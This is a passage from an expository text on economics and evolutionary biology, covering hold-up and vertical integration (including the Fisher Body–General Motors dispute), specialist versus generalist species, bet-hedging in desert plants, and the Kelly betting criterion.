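Partners can also sign a long contract before anyone invests. The contract has to protect both sides. A customer's promise to buy from only one supplier protects the supplier's investment, but it also lets the supplier raise its price, so the customer will want a price formula too. No contract can cover every future event, and enforcing one can be slow. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which canceled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, lawsuits over the cancellation were still going on, and customers that had settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts promised.

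Reputation can protect an investment when the courts do not. A firm will keep its word if the future business it would lose is worth more than the gain from cheating. Suppose the publisher could gain $60,000 by underpaying for 30 days before losing its printer. At 1% interest a month, the publisher would keep its word if it expected the relationship to be worth more than $600 a month forever. If the relationship had only a year left, it would have to be worth more than about $5,300 a month. In the final month, the prospect of future business cannot deter cheating, although a firm that hopes to sell its brand name still has a reputation to protect.

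Partners can also make themselves depend on each other. Tastee-Freez, an ice cream chain, required its franchisees to buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which it rented them for a dollar a month. Klein and colleagues believe this was meant to reduce the equipment's resale value if a franchisee lost the franchise, so that franchisees would keep up quality. The arrangement also left franchisees exposed to the company, but a company that ended franchises without good reason would find it harder to sell new ones.

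The last remedy is common ownership, which economists call vertical integration when one firm owns successive stages of production, such as making car bodies and assembling cars. Klein and colleagues predict more integration where quasi-rents are larger, because they expect the cost of protecting these quasi-rents by contract to rise faster than the cost of managing both stages in one firm. But a manager who no longer owns the business has less reason to make it profitable.

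Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of who should own assets such as machines and buildings. Contracts are incomplete, and the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in situations they don't cover. The owner can therefore bargain for a larger share of the surplus, which gives the owner more reason to invest and the other side less. For this reason, the party whose investment adds most should usually own the assets.

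Suppose the customer can also invest, spending m on marketing to add a surplus of 4√m. If the two firms are separate and split the surplus equally, the total net gain is 21.75. Suppose that owning both businesses raises the owner's share to three-quarters. If the supplier is the owner, the total rises to about 25.2. If the customer is the owner, it falls to about 14.7, because the supplier, whose investment is more valuable, invests less. Integration can therefore reduce the total gain if the wrong firm becomes the owner.

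Nobody can buy skills outright, but Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, describes Hart's argument that owning machines gives some control over the people whose skills are useful only with those machines. The most famous case in this literature raises doubts about how far that control extends.

### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

Fisher Body, a company run by six brothers, made car bodies for several manufacturers. In 1919 General Motors (GM) bought 60% of its shares and signed a ten-year contract to buy bodies from it at cost plus 17.6%. Fisher could still supply other carmakers, and a voting trust left the brothers in effective control for five years. GM bought the other 40% in 1926.

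In Klein and colleagues' 1978 account, GM had promised to buy almost all its closed bodies (those with a solid roof) from Fisher, which protected Fisher's investment. The price formula was supposed to protect GM. Then demand for closed cars soared. GM thought the formula now gave Fisher too much, and Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's. By 1924 GM found the relationship intolerable. Klein later added that Fisher had used inefficient, labor-intensive methods because the contract let it add 17.6% to every dollar of wages.

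The story became the standard example of hold-up, but *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics* (Langlois, 2018) counts at least five papers attacking it. Coase, who had asked in 1937 why some production takes place inside firms and some through markets, checked where Fisher built its new plants and found that they were near GM's. He also found no evidence that Fisher used inefficient methods, which would have hurt its profits from other carmakers. By 1924, three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's executive committee. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) also concludes that the two companies worked together with trust rather than opportunism.

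In his reply, *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), Klein agreed that the contract had worked well until 1924. He lists 14 assembly plants that Fisher built or bought in those years, 12 of them near GM facilities. He now placed the hold-up in 1925 and 1926, when GM's output rose by 42% and then 48% and most buyers switched to closed cars. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies next to the Buick factory in Flint, but Fisher kept making them in Detroit, 57 miles away. In Klein's view, this saved Fisher the cost of a new plant while GM paid for the extra transport and labor, plus a 17.6% markup. Alfred Sloan, who was GM's president in those years, testified in the 1950s that the contract had become "burdensome" and that buying the rest of Fisher was "a must".

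Freeland accepts that the Flint dispute helped bring about the merger but doesn't consider it a hold-up. Fisher's largest plant was in Detroit and also served Chrysler. Since 1924 the brothers' bonuses had depended on GM's results instead of Fisher's, so they had less to gain by overcharging GM, but they still held a large block of Fisher shares. The voting trust had expired in 1924, and Freeland argues that GM could have used its 60% stake to overrule Fisher. Klein answers that GM had a legal duty to respect the interests of Fisher's other shareholders.

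Even in Klein's account, Fisher had good reason to hesitate before building a plant in Flint. The plant would have been useful mainly to GM, and only three or four years of the contract would have remained once the plant was finished. GM could then have held Fisher up for better terms.

Freeland finds other motives for the merger. GM wanted to keep the brothers' skills, design bodies and chassis together, pay for rapid expansion and stop Fisher from supplying its rivals. GM paid $136 million in stock for shares with a market value of $92.3 million. Klein sees the purchase as a payment to end the hold-up, but the high price could equally reflect GM's wish to keep the brothers. Sloan rejected a plan to push down Fisher's share price because it might have driven them away.

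Klein later argued that there had been an earlier hold-up, in 1922. GM had asked for new body plants next to its Chevrolet factories and ended up financing about half of them, while the price formula stayed the same. Brooks, in *The holdup game*, replies that the contract didn't say who should pay for such plants and that GM could go elsewhere if Fisher rejected its orders. Brooks had been Coase's research assistant on the case, but his argument rests on the contract and the minutes of a 1922 meeting. The minutes record an agreement that GM should own the plants and lease them to Fisher, so that Fisher would not have to issue more securities. A customer that pays for part of a specialized plant may be giving in to a hold-up or using the cost-sharing remedy described above.

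The records therefore contradict the original story about plant locations, as Klein has accepted. They show a real dispute over Flint, but they don't establish that Fisher took more than it was entitled to, because the contract didn't cover the main points. Klein and Coase disagree partly about the meaning of "hold-up". Klein applies the term whenever one side uses an unforeseen gap in a contract to take some of the return on the other's investment, even without deception. Coase called the same events a normal business dispute.

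Freeland argues that a hold-up did occur, but after the merger. GM now owned Fisher's plants but still needed the brothers, who could leave. In 1934 William du Pont described their threat to leave together as "almost a hold up", a remark Brooks quotes from Freeland's research. Buying the company had settled where to put the plants, but it hadn't given GM control of the brothers' skills.

### What does the wider evidence show?

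Coal contracts provide better evidence than one disputed merger, because there are many of them and power stations differ in how much they depend on a particular mine. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, examined 277 contracts between US coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the parties signed longer contracts where relationship-specific investments were more important. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, found largely the same pattern in a single mining region, though some of their results contradicted the theory.

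Such comparisons can't easily show whether specialized plants lead to long contracts or the reverse, since a utility with a long contract also has more reason to build a specialized plant. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, used a 1990 change in US air pollution law to address this problem. Utilities that became less tied to particular suppliers moved to shorter contracts with fixed prices. This is stronger support for the theory because the change began with the law rather than with the utilities' choice of contract.

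Contracts became shorter across the industry too. According to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, the average fell from about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, but spot markets still accounted for only about 15% of sales. Besides specificity, a desire to avoid price risk seems to have led some plants to sign long contracts. Jha's study, described in *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants*, covered almost every US power plant from 1983 to 1997 and found that plants facing more uncertain spot prices signed longer contracts.

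Studies of whether firms make a component or buy it also tend to support the theory. Klein quotes the economist Michael Whinston, who in 2001 called the link between specific investment and integration "one of the great success stories in industrial organization". But there are exceptions. A. O. Smith made car frames in Milwaukee, hundreds of miles from its main customer, GM. Much of its highly automated plant was specific to GM's cars, yet Coase found that the two companies had remained separate and on good terms for decades. Conversely, Ford bought the spark plug maker Autolite, although spark plugs are easy to standardize. Klein and colleagues concede that something else must explain this merger.

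The coal studies partly support both sides of the Fisher Body argument. Dependence on a partner affects how firms organize their dealings, as Klein maintains. But mines and utilities with a lot at stake usually manage with long contracts, as Coase would expect.

### When is the investment worth making anyway?

In the earlier example, a supplier that keeps a share s of the surplus gains 25s² by specializing. If a general-purpose investment would earn it 9, the supplier does better by specializing when it expects to keep more than 60% of the surplus. If the general-purpose investment would earn 16, it needs to keep more than 80%. Specializing can therefore be worthwhile despite a substantial risk of hold-up if it is much more productive than the alternative.

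The share of the return an investor can expect depends partly on who else would use the asset. If the second publisher in the printing example would pay $4,500 instead of $3,500, the first could take only $1,000 a day from the press owner. The share also depends on how much the partner would lose if the relationship ended, and on whether the contract will last as long as the equipment, which was Fisher's difficulty in Flint.

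An advance payment can make the investment worthwhile even if the supplier still expects to lose half the surplus. Suppose the supplier's alternative is worth 9 and the customer pays 3 before the supplier invests. The supplier then gains 9.25 by specializing and the customer gains 9.5, so both prefer to go ahead. But the supplier will still spend only 6.25, because the advance doesn't change what it keeps from each extra dollar it invests. It would spend 25 only if the customer shared the cost or made a credible promise about the price.

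## Do specialist species do better than generalists, and do their lineages last?

Natural selection, rather than a decision, can make a species a specialist over many generations. Comparing specialists with generalists is much like Stigler's choice between two plants, with habitats or foods in place of levels of output. Over a few generations, the type that leaves more offspring does better. Over millions of years, it also matters whether a lineage, meaning a species and all its descendants, survives and keeps producing new species.

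### When does a specialist beat a generalist?

In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins developed a standard way to compare specialists and generalists. Each type's fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves, is plotted for two habitats as a single point on a graph. The points for all the types that could evolve form the fitness set. When every generation meets both habitats, selection favors the type with the highest average fitness, weighted by how often it meets each habitat.

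Suppose an insect can live on two plants, A and B, and lands on them at random.

| Type | Score on A | Score on B | Average if 25% of plants are A | Average if 50% are A | Average if 75% are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Specialist on B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Efficient generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Inefficient generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

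If the two plants are equally common, each specialist averages 0.6. That is less than the efficient generalist, which scores 0.7 on both plants, but more than the inefficient one, which scores 0.5 on both. The efficient generalist does best as long as plant A makes up between 37.5% and 62.5% of the plants. The inefficient generalist never does best, because the specialist on the more common plant always averages at least 0.6.

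On the graph, a straight line joins the two specialists' points and passes through the point where fitness is 0.6 on both plants. If the fitness set bulges beyond that line, some generalist does best when the habitats are about equally common. If the set bends inward, a specialist does best whatever the mix of habitats.

The result changes if an insect can search for its preferred plant. A specialist on A that lost 20% of its offspring to the search but then always found plant A would score 0.8 and beat the efficient generalist, even with the plants equally common. But specialists do worse if whole generations meet only one of the plants, because geometric mean growth then matters more than the ordinary average.

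### Does breadth have a cost?

A population that spends a long time in one environment can lose its other abilities for two different reasons, as Cooper (2014) explains in *The Origins of Specialization*. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, mutations that help in the present environment do harm in others. Breadth then limits performance in the present environment, as the saying "jack of all trades, master of none" assumes, so selection reduces it. Under mutation accumulation, mutations damage abilities that the population isn't using. Selection doesn't remove these mutations because they do no harm for now, so breadth decays even though it doesn't limit performance.

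The biologist Richard Lenski began the best-known test in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid in which glucose is the only food that the original bacteria could use. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria's fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%.

In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski measured the bacteria's respiration on 95 foods and found many losses of function. Separate populations had often lost the same functions, mostly while they were adapting fastest to glucose. Random damage would rarely affect the same functions in each population, so Cooper and Lenski attributed the losses mainly to antagonistic pleiotropy. Some populations had evolved faulty DNA repair, which raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. If mutation accumulation were the main cause, these "mutators" should have lost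 many more functions than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test. It showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had clearly improved, and failed to detect that one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, so they measured growth directly. The table counts the combinations of strain and food in which the evolved bacteria grew faster or slower than their ancestors.

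| Populations | 20,000 generations: faster | 20,000 generations: slower | 50,000 generations: faster | 50,000 generations: slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| All | 165 | 99 | 119 | 167 |

Gains outnumbered losses at 20,000 generations, although Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the earlier test showed losses. By 50,000 generations, after about 20 years on glucose, losses outnumbered gains, but only because of the mutators. Populations with a normal mutation rate still had more gains than losses. This suggests that the losses came from slow mutation accumulation.

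Mutations often make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can offset this. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, mutators regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had stopped growing on a food. The other populations did so in 6 of 23 such cases.

However, some of the "unused" abilities may have been useful, because glucose was not quite the only food in the flask. The bacteria release acetate, and dying cells spill other nutrients. By 20,000 generations, the most consistent improvement was in growth on acetate.

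Lenski's bacteria do show some trade-offs. Every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early in the experiment. All of them also came to grow worse in hot and cold conditions. *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* (Cooper, Bennett and Lenski, 2001) found that mutators declined no more than the rest, which suggests a trade-off rather than decay. But *The Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits* (Grant) found that the bacteria kept and even improved their ability to grow without oxygen through 50,000 generations of relaxed selection for it. Grant attributes this to links between the processes behind growth with and without oxygen.

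It is hard to predict which abilities will conflict. Leiby and Marx found that the similarity between how a food and glucose are processed did not predict whether growth on that food would improve or decline, although *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* (2016) starts from the principle that similar tasks interfere less. Leiby and Marx also note that trade-offs emerge much faster, within tens or hundreds of generations, when a population faces several foods or places and selection acts on different abilities at the same time.

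Comparisons between species can also reveal a disadvantage of breadth. One survey, *Factors driving metabolic diversity in the budding yeast subphylum* (2018), found no two abilities that completely ruled each other out, but it recorded only whether each yeast could grow on a food, not how fast. *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (Opulente, LaBella and colleagues, 2024) measured the growth rates of 853 yeast strains on 18 carbon sources, most of them sugars. The median specialist could use four carbon sources and the median generalist 12.

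Generalist yeasts tended to grow faster than specialists on the foods they could use, the opposite of what we would expect if breadth slowed growth. Only 15% of specialists' growth rates were in the fastest quarter, compared with 33% of generalists'. Counting only each strain's best food widened the gap to 9% against 43%. Specialists were not the fastest growers on any of the 18 foods. Generalists did carry about 36 more genes for each extra food they could use, but that is a small addition to the yeast average of nearly 6,000.

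The yeasts grew in a laboratory, so specialists might still have an advantage in the wild, for instance where food is scarce. Opulente and colleagues knew only one place of origin for each strain and could not test which environments favor specialists. But if these growth rates reflect fitness, the best generalists match or beat the specialists in every habitat, and under Levins's model selection would favor generalists in any mix of habitats. Specialists would then exist because lineages lose abilities they rarely use. This fits the yeasts' history, in which specialists arose repeatedly through gene loss.

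### Can specialists become generalists again?

A lineage may lose an ability without harm and still be unable to cope when conditions change. This is why biologists have long suspected that specialization is an evolutionary dead end. The hypothesis combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that specialists rarely evolve back into generalists, and the second is that specialist lineages die out more often or form fewer new species.

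Biologists use phylogenies, family trees of species usually based on DNA, to test whether specialists can evolve back into generalists. They use the living species at the tips of the tree to estimate which ancestors were specialists and how often lineages switched between specialist and generalist.

Nosil (2002), in *Transition Rates between Specialization and Generalization in Phytophagous Insects*, estimated these rates for 15 groups of plant-eating insects. On average, the rate of change from generalist to specialist was 1.47 or 1.76 times the reverse rate, depending on how the analysis set the branch lengths of the evolutionary trees. The insects therefore seemed to evolve toward specialization more readily than away from it, but in some groups the reverse rate was higher.

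Even this modest lean may be partly an artifact of the method. Nosil and Mooers (2005), in *Testing Hypotheses about Ecological Specialization Using Phylogenetic Trees*, showed that the method tends to give higher rates of switching toward whichever type is more common. Suppose 80% of the species in a group are specialists, and both types form new species and die out at the same rates. The share can stay at 80% only if each generalist lineage switches four times as often as each specialist lineage. But specialists could also make up 80% because they form new species faster, or because the group began with specialists and has had little time to change. A method that doesn't account for these possibilities will still give a high rate toward specialization.

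Nosil and Mooers therefore tested whether the data could fit models in which lineages evolved only from generalist to specialist, or only the reverse. They usually rejected these models strongly, whatever the share of specialists. They also found two cases in which generalists had clearly descended from specialists. For that inference to be wrong, specialization would have to be 100 times as likely as the reverse in one case and 5,000 times as likely in the other.

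Different methods can give opposite answers for the same species. Stireman (2005), in *The evolution of generalization?*, studied 49 species of tachinid flies, whose larvae live inside other insects. The history with the fewest changes had seven switches from specialist to generalist and none in the other direction. But in a model that allowed the two rates to differ, the estimated rate of switching toward specialization was almost four times the rate toward generalization. This model fitted the data significantly better than one with equal rates. Most of the living species are specialists, so the simplest history starts with a specialist ancestor, but under the model, frequent switching toward specialization can produce the same pattern. Stireman concluded that both methods had given misleading results and that biologists need evidence from outside the evolutionary tree.

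Some individual cases are easier to interpret. *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* (Colles, Liow and Prinzing, 2009) describes *Dalechampia*, a group of plants that relied on specialized resin-collecting pollinators in mainland Africa. Madagascar lacked those pollinators, and the plants that reached the island came to use a wider range of insects. By contrast, the *Dendroctonus* beetles that feed on a single genus of trees appear only near the tips of their evolutionary tree, as the dead-end hypothesis predicts.

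The largest of these studies, *Linking Ecological Specialization to Its Macroevolutionary Consequences* (Zenil-Ferguson, McEntee and colleagues, 2022), compared 3,224 species of passerines, the group of birds that includes songbirds. Some build open cups, some build domed nests, and others nest only in holes. Holes reduce nest failures by about 43%, but most hole nesters can't dig their own and must compete for the few available. The study estimated that hole-nesting lineages had about a 1.6% chance per million years of switching to another kind of nest, while other lineages had only a 0.1% to 0.2% chance of switching to holes.

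Only about one in seven of these species nests in holes, so the bias that Nosil and Mooers identified would also produce a high rate of leaving them. Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation by finding that hole nesters form new species and die out at about the same overall rate as other passerines. They were less certain whether the first passerines nested in holes. The estimated probability was 70% when the tree included a hole-nesting parrot for comparison, but only 41% without it.

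In other groups, change runs mostly in one direction. *Evolution of habitat preference in 243 species of Bent-toed geckos* (2020) found that generalists became habitat specialists more often than the reverse. *The evolution of the traplining pollinator role in hummingbirds* (2022) found that several territorial lineages had become "trapliners", which visit scattered flowers along a route instead of defending a patch. Trapliners rarely became territorial again, and those that did defended territories only some of the time. Specialization is reversible in many groups, but how easily probably depends on what the lineage would have to regain. A bird can start using a different kind of nest largely by changing its behavior, but a yeast that has lost the genes for digesting a sugar needs those genes or a substitute.

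### Do specialist lineages form fewer new species?

The dead-end hypothesis also predicts that specialists have a lower diversification rate, the rate at which lineages split into new species minus the rate at which they die out. Trapliners rarely go back, yet some groups of them have diversified quickly for hummingbirds, so a lineage that rarely goes back doesn't necessarily diversify slowly.

Day, Hua and Bromham (2016), in *Is specialization an evolutionary dead end?*, applied the same tests to ten phylogenies in which specialization had evolved several times. Two of them, for plants with specialized pollinators and flies with specialized hosts, suggested that specialists diversified less or that specialization did not last. Most of the others showed patterns that could have arisen if specialization had no effect. This weakens the idea that specialization is generally a dead end, but it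 may still have had an effect in those groups, because such tests can easily miss a modest effect in a small tree. The ten also included Stireman's flies, in which the simplest reconstruction of their history had shown generalists evolving from specialists.

Large trees can also mislead when a model leaves out other causes of diversification. When Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues used a model in which only nest type affected diversification, hole nesters appeared to diversify faster than dome nesters and at least as fast as cup nesters. This could happen if one branch of the family that happened to nest in holes reached a region with few competitors and split into many species. The model would then attribute the rapid diversification to hole nesting. Adding "hidden states", which allow rates to vary for unmeasured reasons, removed the differences between nest types.

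Extinction is also hard to estimate from living species. Lineages that died out completely leave no branch on the tree, so very different histories of speciation and extinction can fit the same tree. Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues could not remove this problem, but they repeated the analysis with extinction rates set to at least 80% of speciation rates and still found no difference between nest types.

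They also surveyed the research that followed Day and colleagues' study. Most of it found either no link between specialization and diversification or faster diversification among specialists, and only a few studies supported the idea that specialization is an evolutionary dead end. More recent work is similarly mixed. *Niche breadth specialization impacts ecological and evolutionary adaptation following environmental change* (2024) compared organisms that tolerate a narrow range of acidity with organisms that tolerate a wide range. Generalists did better immediately after a change, specialists adapted better to extreme conditions, and the two diversified at the same rate.

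*A phylogenetic study to assess the link between biome specialization and diversification* (2022) found an average diversification rate of 0.16 for swallowtail butterflies that live in only one biome, such as tropical rainforest, and 0.08 for those that live in six. The rates varied a lot within these groups. Faster diversification may also lead to specialization, since a species that split off recently has had less time to spread into other biomes.

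Two recent studies of microbes found large differences between specialists and generalists, but their results deserve less weight because both used a model without hidden states, the type that gave misleading results for the birds. *Ecological and evolutionary processes involved in shaping microbial habitat generalists and specialists* (2024) found that specialist bacteria and similar microbes in city parks formed species almost twice as fast as generalists and died out at about a thirtieth of the rate. *Bacterial generalists and fungal specialists play important roles in maintaining community stability* (2025) estimated that, among bacteria living with algae, the speciation rate was 122.69 for generalists and 0.01 for specialists, while among fungi the specialists had the higher rate.

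### Are specialists more likely to die out?

Evidence about living species looks much worse for specialists. Colles and colleagues reviewed studies of recent population declines and found that species with narrow habitat requirements usually fared worse, including birds, bats, bumblebees and plants. Specialists also seemed to be at higher risk in 13 of 15 studies of insects and the plants they depend on. The evidence on diet was less consistent, and studies of bats and bumblebees found no link between a narrow diet and decline.

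Some of this risk may come from having a small range rather than a narrow niche. An insect that eats only one common grass could live across a continent, while one that eats almost anything might live on a single island, where one disaster could wipe it out. But specialists often have small ranges, so the two effects are hard to separate. Colles and colleagues cite a study in which butterflies with limited ranges faced three times the extinction risk of widespread ones. A wide range can also broaden a species' niche, since the species meets more foods and habitats and may come to use them. Vamosi, Armbruster and Renner (2014), in *Evolutionary ecology of specialization*, regard the role of range as an open question. They add that a species can be a specialist in one respect and a generalist in another, so the apparent effect of specialization depends partly on what researchers measure.

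Sampling can also make a generalist look like a specialist. A biologist who sees a rare species only three times can record it in at most three habitats, even if it lives in many more. Farming and building can have a similar effect. If a species can live in several natural habitats but only one remains in the region, it will look like a declining specialist, although it is declining because it lost the other habitats.

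Fossils record extinctions directly and over longer periods. In Colles and colleagues' review, 10 of 16 fossil studies suggested that specialization shortens the time a species or group lasts. Four of six studies found that specialists were less likely to survive major extinctions. When the dinosaurs died out, for instance, sea urchins with mixed diets survived better than plant-eating ones, as did insects that fed on many kinds of plants compared with those that fed on few. Members of the dog family that ate almost nothing but meat also did not last as long as those with broader diets.

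Fossils show a clearer pattern for diet than for habitat. A narrow diet reduced survival in eight of ten studies, while studies of habitat split four to four. The pattern is reversed in living species, where habitat specialists are in more danger. Researchers have to infer many extinct animals' diets from features such as teeth, and studies that do so find shorter survival more often than studies with direct evidence of how the animals lived.

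Specialists do much better in phylogenetic studies. In about 80% of those that Colles and colleagues reviewed, specialists had evolved into generalists or at least survived. Biases explain part of the difference. Among the few studies without the main biases, specialists fared worse than generalists in 73% of studies of living populations, 45% of fossil studies and 43% of phylogenetic studies.

The rest of the difference may arise partly because a lineage can last even if its species are short-lived. Suppose that specialist species split at a rate of 0.3 per million years and die out at a rate of 0.2, while generalists split at 0.15 and die out at 0.05. The average specialist species then lasts 5 million years and the average generalist 20 million, yet both lineages grow at the same net rate of 0.1. A fossil study would find that specialization shortens a species' life, a phylogenetic study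 would find no effect on diversification, and both would be right. But when specialists disappear within decades because people have destroyed their habitat, new species can't form fast enough to replace them.

Colles and colleagues suggest that the reason for specializing matters too. Some animals have teeth or digestive systems that suit only one kind of food, so they struggle if it disappears. Others could eat several foods but have enough time to search for the best one, and they can switch if necessary. In the terms used for firms, an insect that eats one plant but can still digest others has specialized without giving up its options. Fossil studies often identify specialists from body parts that restrict what an animal can eat, whereas many phylogenetic studies concern insects that may be choosing among plants. This difference could explain some of the disagreement, but testing it would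 require finding out what specialists can use as well as what they normally use.

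## How should a stake be divided when the environment is unpredictable?

The insects in Levins's comparison met both host plants in every generation, so good results on one plant made up for bad results on the other within the same year. An annual desert plant has no such protection. If the rains fail, they fail for all its seedlings at once, and the next generation starts from whatever is left.

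Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A specialist's population doubles in a good year and falls to 40% of its size in a bad one, while a generalist's grows by 5% every year. The specialist's yearly growth factors, 2.0 and 0.4, average 1.2, which is higher than the generalist's 1.05. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the specialist's population by 0.8. Its geometric mean growth factor is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89 a year, so the population shrinks over time.

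After ten good years and ten bad ones, the specialist has 11% of its original numbers and the generalist has 265%. Averaged across all possible sequences of 20 years, the specialist's numbers still grow 38-fold, as the ordinary average implies, but a few very lucky sequences account for most of that growth. The specialist has about a 25% chance of being ahead of the generalist after 20 years, and about a 3% chance after 100.

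Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, give an approximation that works when the variation is fairly small:

G ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

Here G is the geometric mean, μ is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean and σ² is the variance of the yearly factors. Bet-hedging therefore works if the variance falls enough to make up for the lower average. In one study, frogs that spawned in several nests had more offspring on average, so bet-hedging wasn't needed to explain their behavior, though it may look like a hedge.

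### How can an organism hedge?

In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen used this reasoning to explain why some seeds of annual plants stay dormant in the soil even when conditions are right for growth. In Cohen's model, a fraction g of the seeds germinates each year. Each germinating seed produces Y new seeds, where Y depends on the weather, and each dormant seed survives the year with probability s. Each year, the number of seeds is therefore multiplied by gY + (1 − g)s.

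Suppose Y is 10 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, the two are equally likely, and 80% of dormant seeds survive.

| Share germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 7.70 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 1.24 |
| 46% | 5.03 | 0.43 | 2.73 | 1.47 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A plant whose seeds all germinate has the highest average growth but dies out in the first bad year. The share of seeds that should germinate each year to maximize long-run growth is (pY − s)/(Y − s), where p is the chance of a good year, Y is the yield per germinated seed in a good year, and s is the fraction of dormant seeds that survive a year. This share is 46% in this example, and would be 78% if four years in five were good. When the yield is very large, the best share is close to p.

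Hedging helps only if bad years are severe enough. If a germinating seed left more than about 0.42 seeds even in a bad year, all the seeds should germinate.

In Cohen's model, dormancy benefits a plant's lineage only because its seeds don't all germinate in the same year. A dormant seed gains no information by waiting, unlike a firm that waits for news before it invests.

An organism can also hedge by doing passably well in every kind of year. Starrfelt and Kokko compare the two methods with an older example, in which dry and wet years are equally likely. The numbers are relative, so 0.8 might stand for 80 seeds per plant.

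| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Conservative hedger | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversified hedger | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The conservative hedger is a generalist with the lowest arithmetic mean of the four, but it would still replace either specialist. The diversified hedger does even better. Its offspring develop at random into one of the two specialist types, 44% for dry years and the rest for wet years. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) describes both hedgers as generalists, the first at the level of the individual and the second at the level of the genotype.

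Each offspring of a diversified hedger takes about as much risk as any other specialist, but the offspring's outcomes are less correlated because some do well in any year. Starrfelt and Kokko regard reducing individual risk and reducing correlation as two ends of a continuum, since a type can do both.

### Do real organisms hedge?

The best field evidence comes from desert annuals in Arizona. *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (Venable, 2007) tested Cohen's prediction that plants should keep more seeds dormant when their reproductive success is less reliable. According to the Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, 21 years of records showed that a smaller fraction of seeds germinated in species whose reproduction varied more from year to year. Rainfall in the growing season drove most of that variation, and some species were much more sensitive to it than others.

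A comparison between species can't rule out other differences that affect germination. Later work on desert winter annuals also calculated the best germination strategy, which corresponded well with what the plants did. The plants seemed to predict good conditions to some extent by varying when they germinated, but not well enough to do without hedging.

Laboratory evidence comes from a 2009 experiment with 12 populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that doesn't normally switch visibly between forms (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011, *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*). The researchers moved each population back and forth between still and shaken broth every three days. At each move they threw out all colonies that looked like the one that had founded the population, and picked a single colony of a new type to start the next round.

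At first, the bacteria met this requirement to look different through a new mutation each round. In the ninth round, two of the 12 populations evolved a type that switched at random between two forms, so some of its offspring always looked different. One of these switching types had accumulated nine mutations, and the last alone was enough to cause the switching.

The experiment shows that random switching can evolve quickly, but it used a rule that directly rewarded being different. Rainey and colleagues consider it likely but unproven that restarting each population from a single cell also removed much of the usual disadvantage of hedging, which is producing offspring poorly suited to the present environment. They also mention an experiment with *Salmonella* in which seven rounds of alternating selection produced no switchers, so a changing environment may not be enough for switching to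 evolve.

In 2011 Andrew Simons reviewed more than 100 studies of possible bet-hedging in 16 phyla and found that most offered only the weaker kinds of evidence. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists Simons's six grades of evidence. The weakest is a description of a trait that might be a hedge. Stronger grades require evidence that the environment varies, that the trait has a genetic basis and that it affects fitness. The two strongest require an experiment showing higher geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment, and a match between the observed amount of hedging and the predicted optimum. The fruit fly study reaches the third grade. It found that flies from Finland and Kenya differ in how much individuals vary in their attraction to light.

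By these standards, desert annuals are a strong case and most other proposed examples are still plausible guesses.

### How much should a gambler bet?

A gambler who reinvests winnings has the same problem as the plant. Kelly (1956) solved it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* while studying communication channels at Bell Labs.

Suppose the gambler wins each bet with probability q, at even odds, and always stakes a fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so over many bets the average growth per bet approaches

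G(f) = q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

Raising the stake slightly increases growth through the wins at a rate of q/(1 + f) and reduces it through the losses at a rate of (1 − q)/(1 − f). Growth is highest when these rates are equal, at f = 2q − 1, a rule called the Kelly criterion. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of wealth on each bet.

The table compares stakes at this 60% chance. The last column shows how much a gambler who starts with 100 has after 60 wins and 40 losses.

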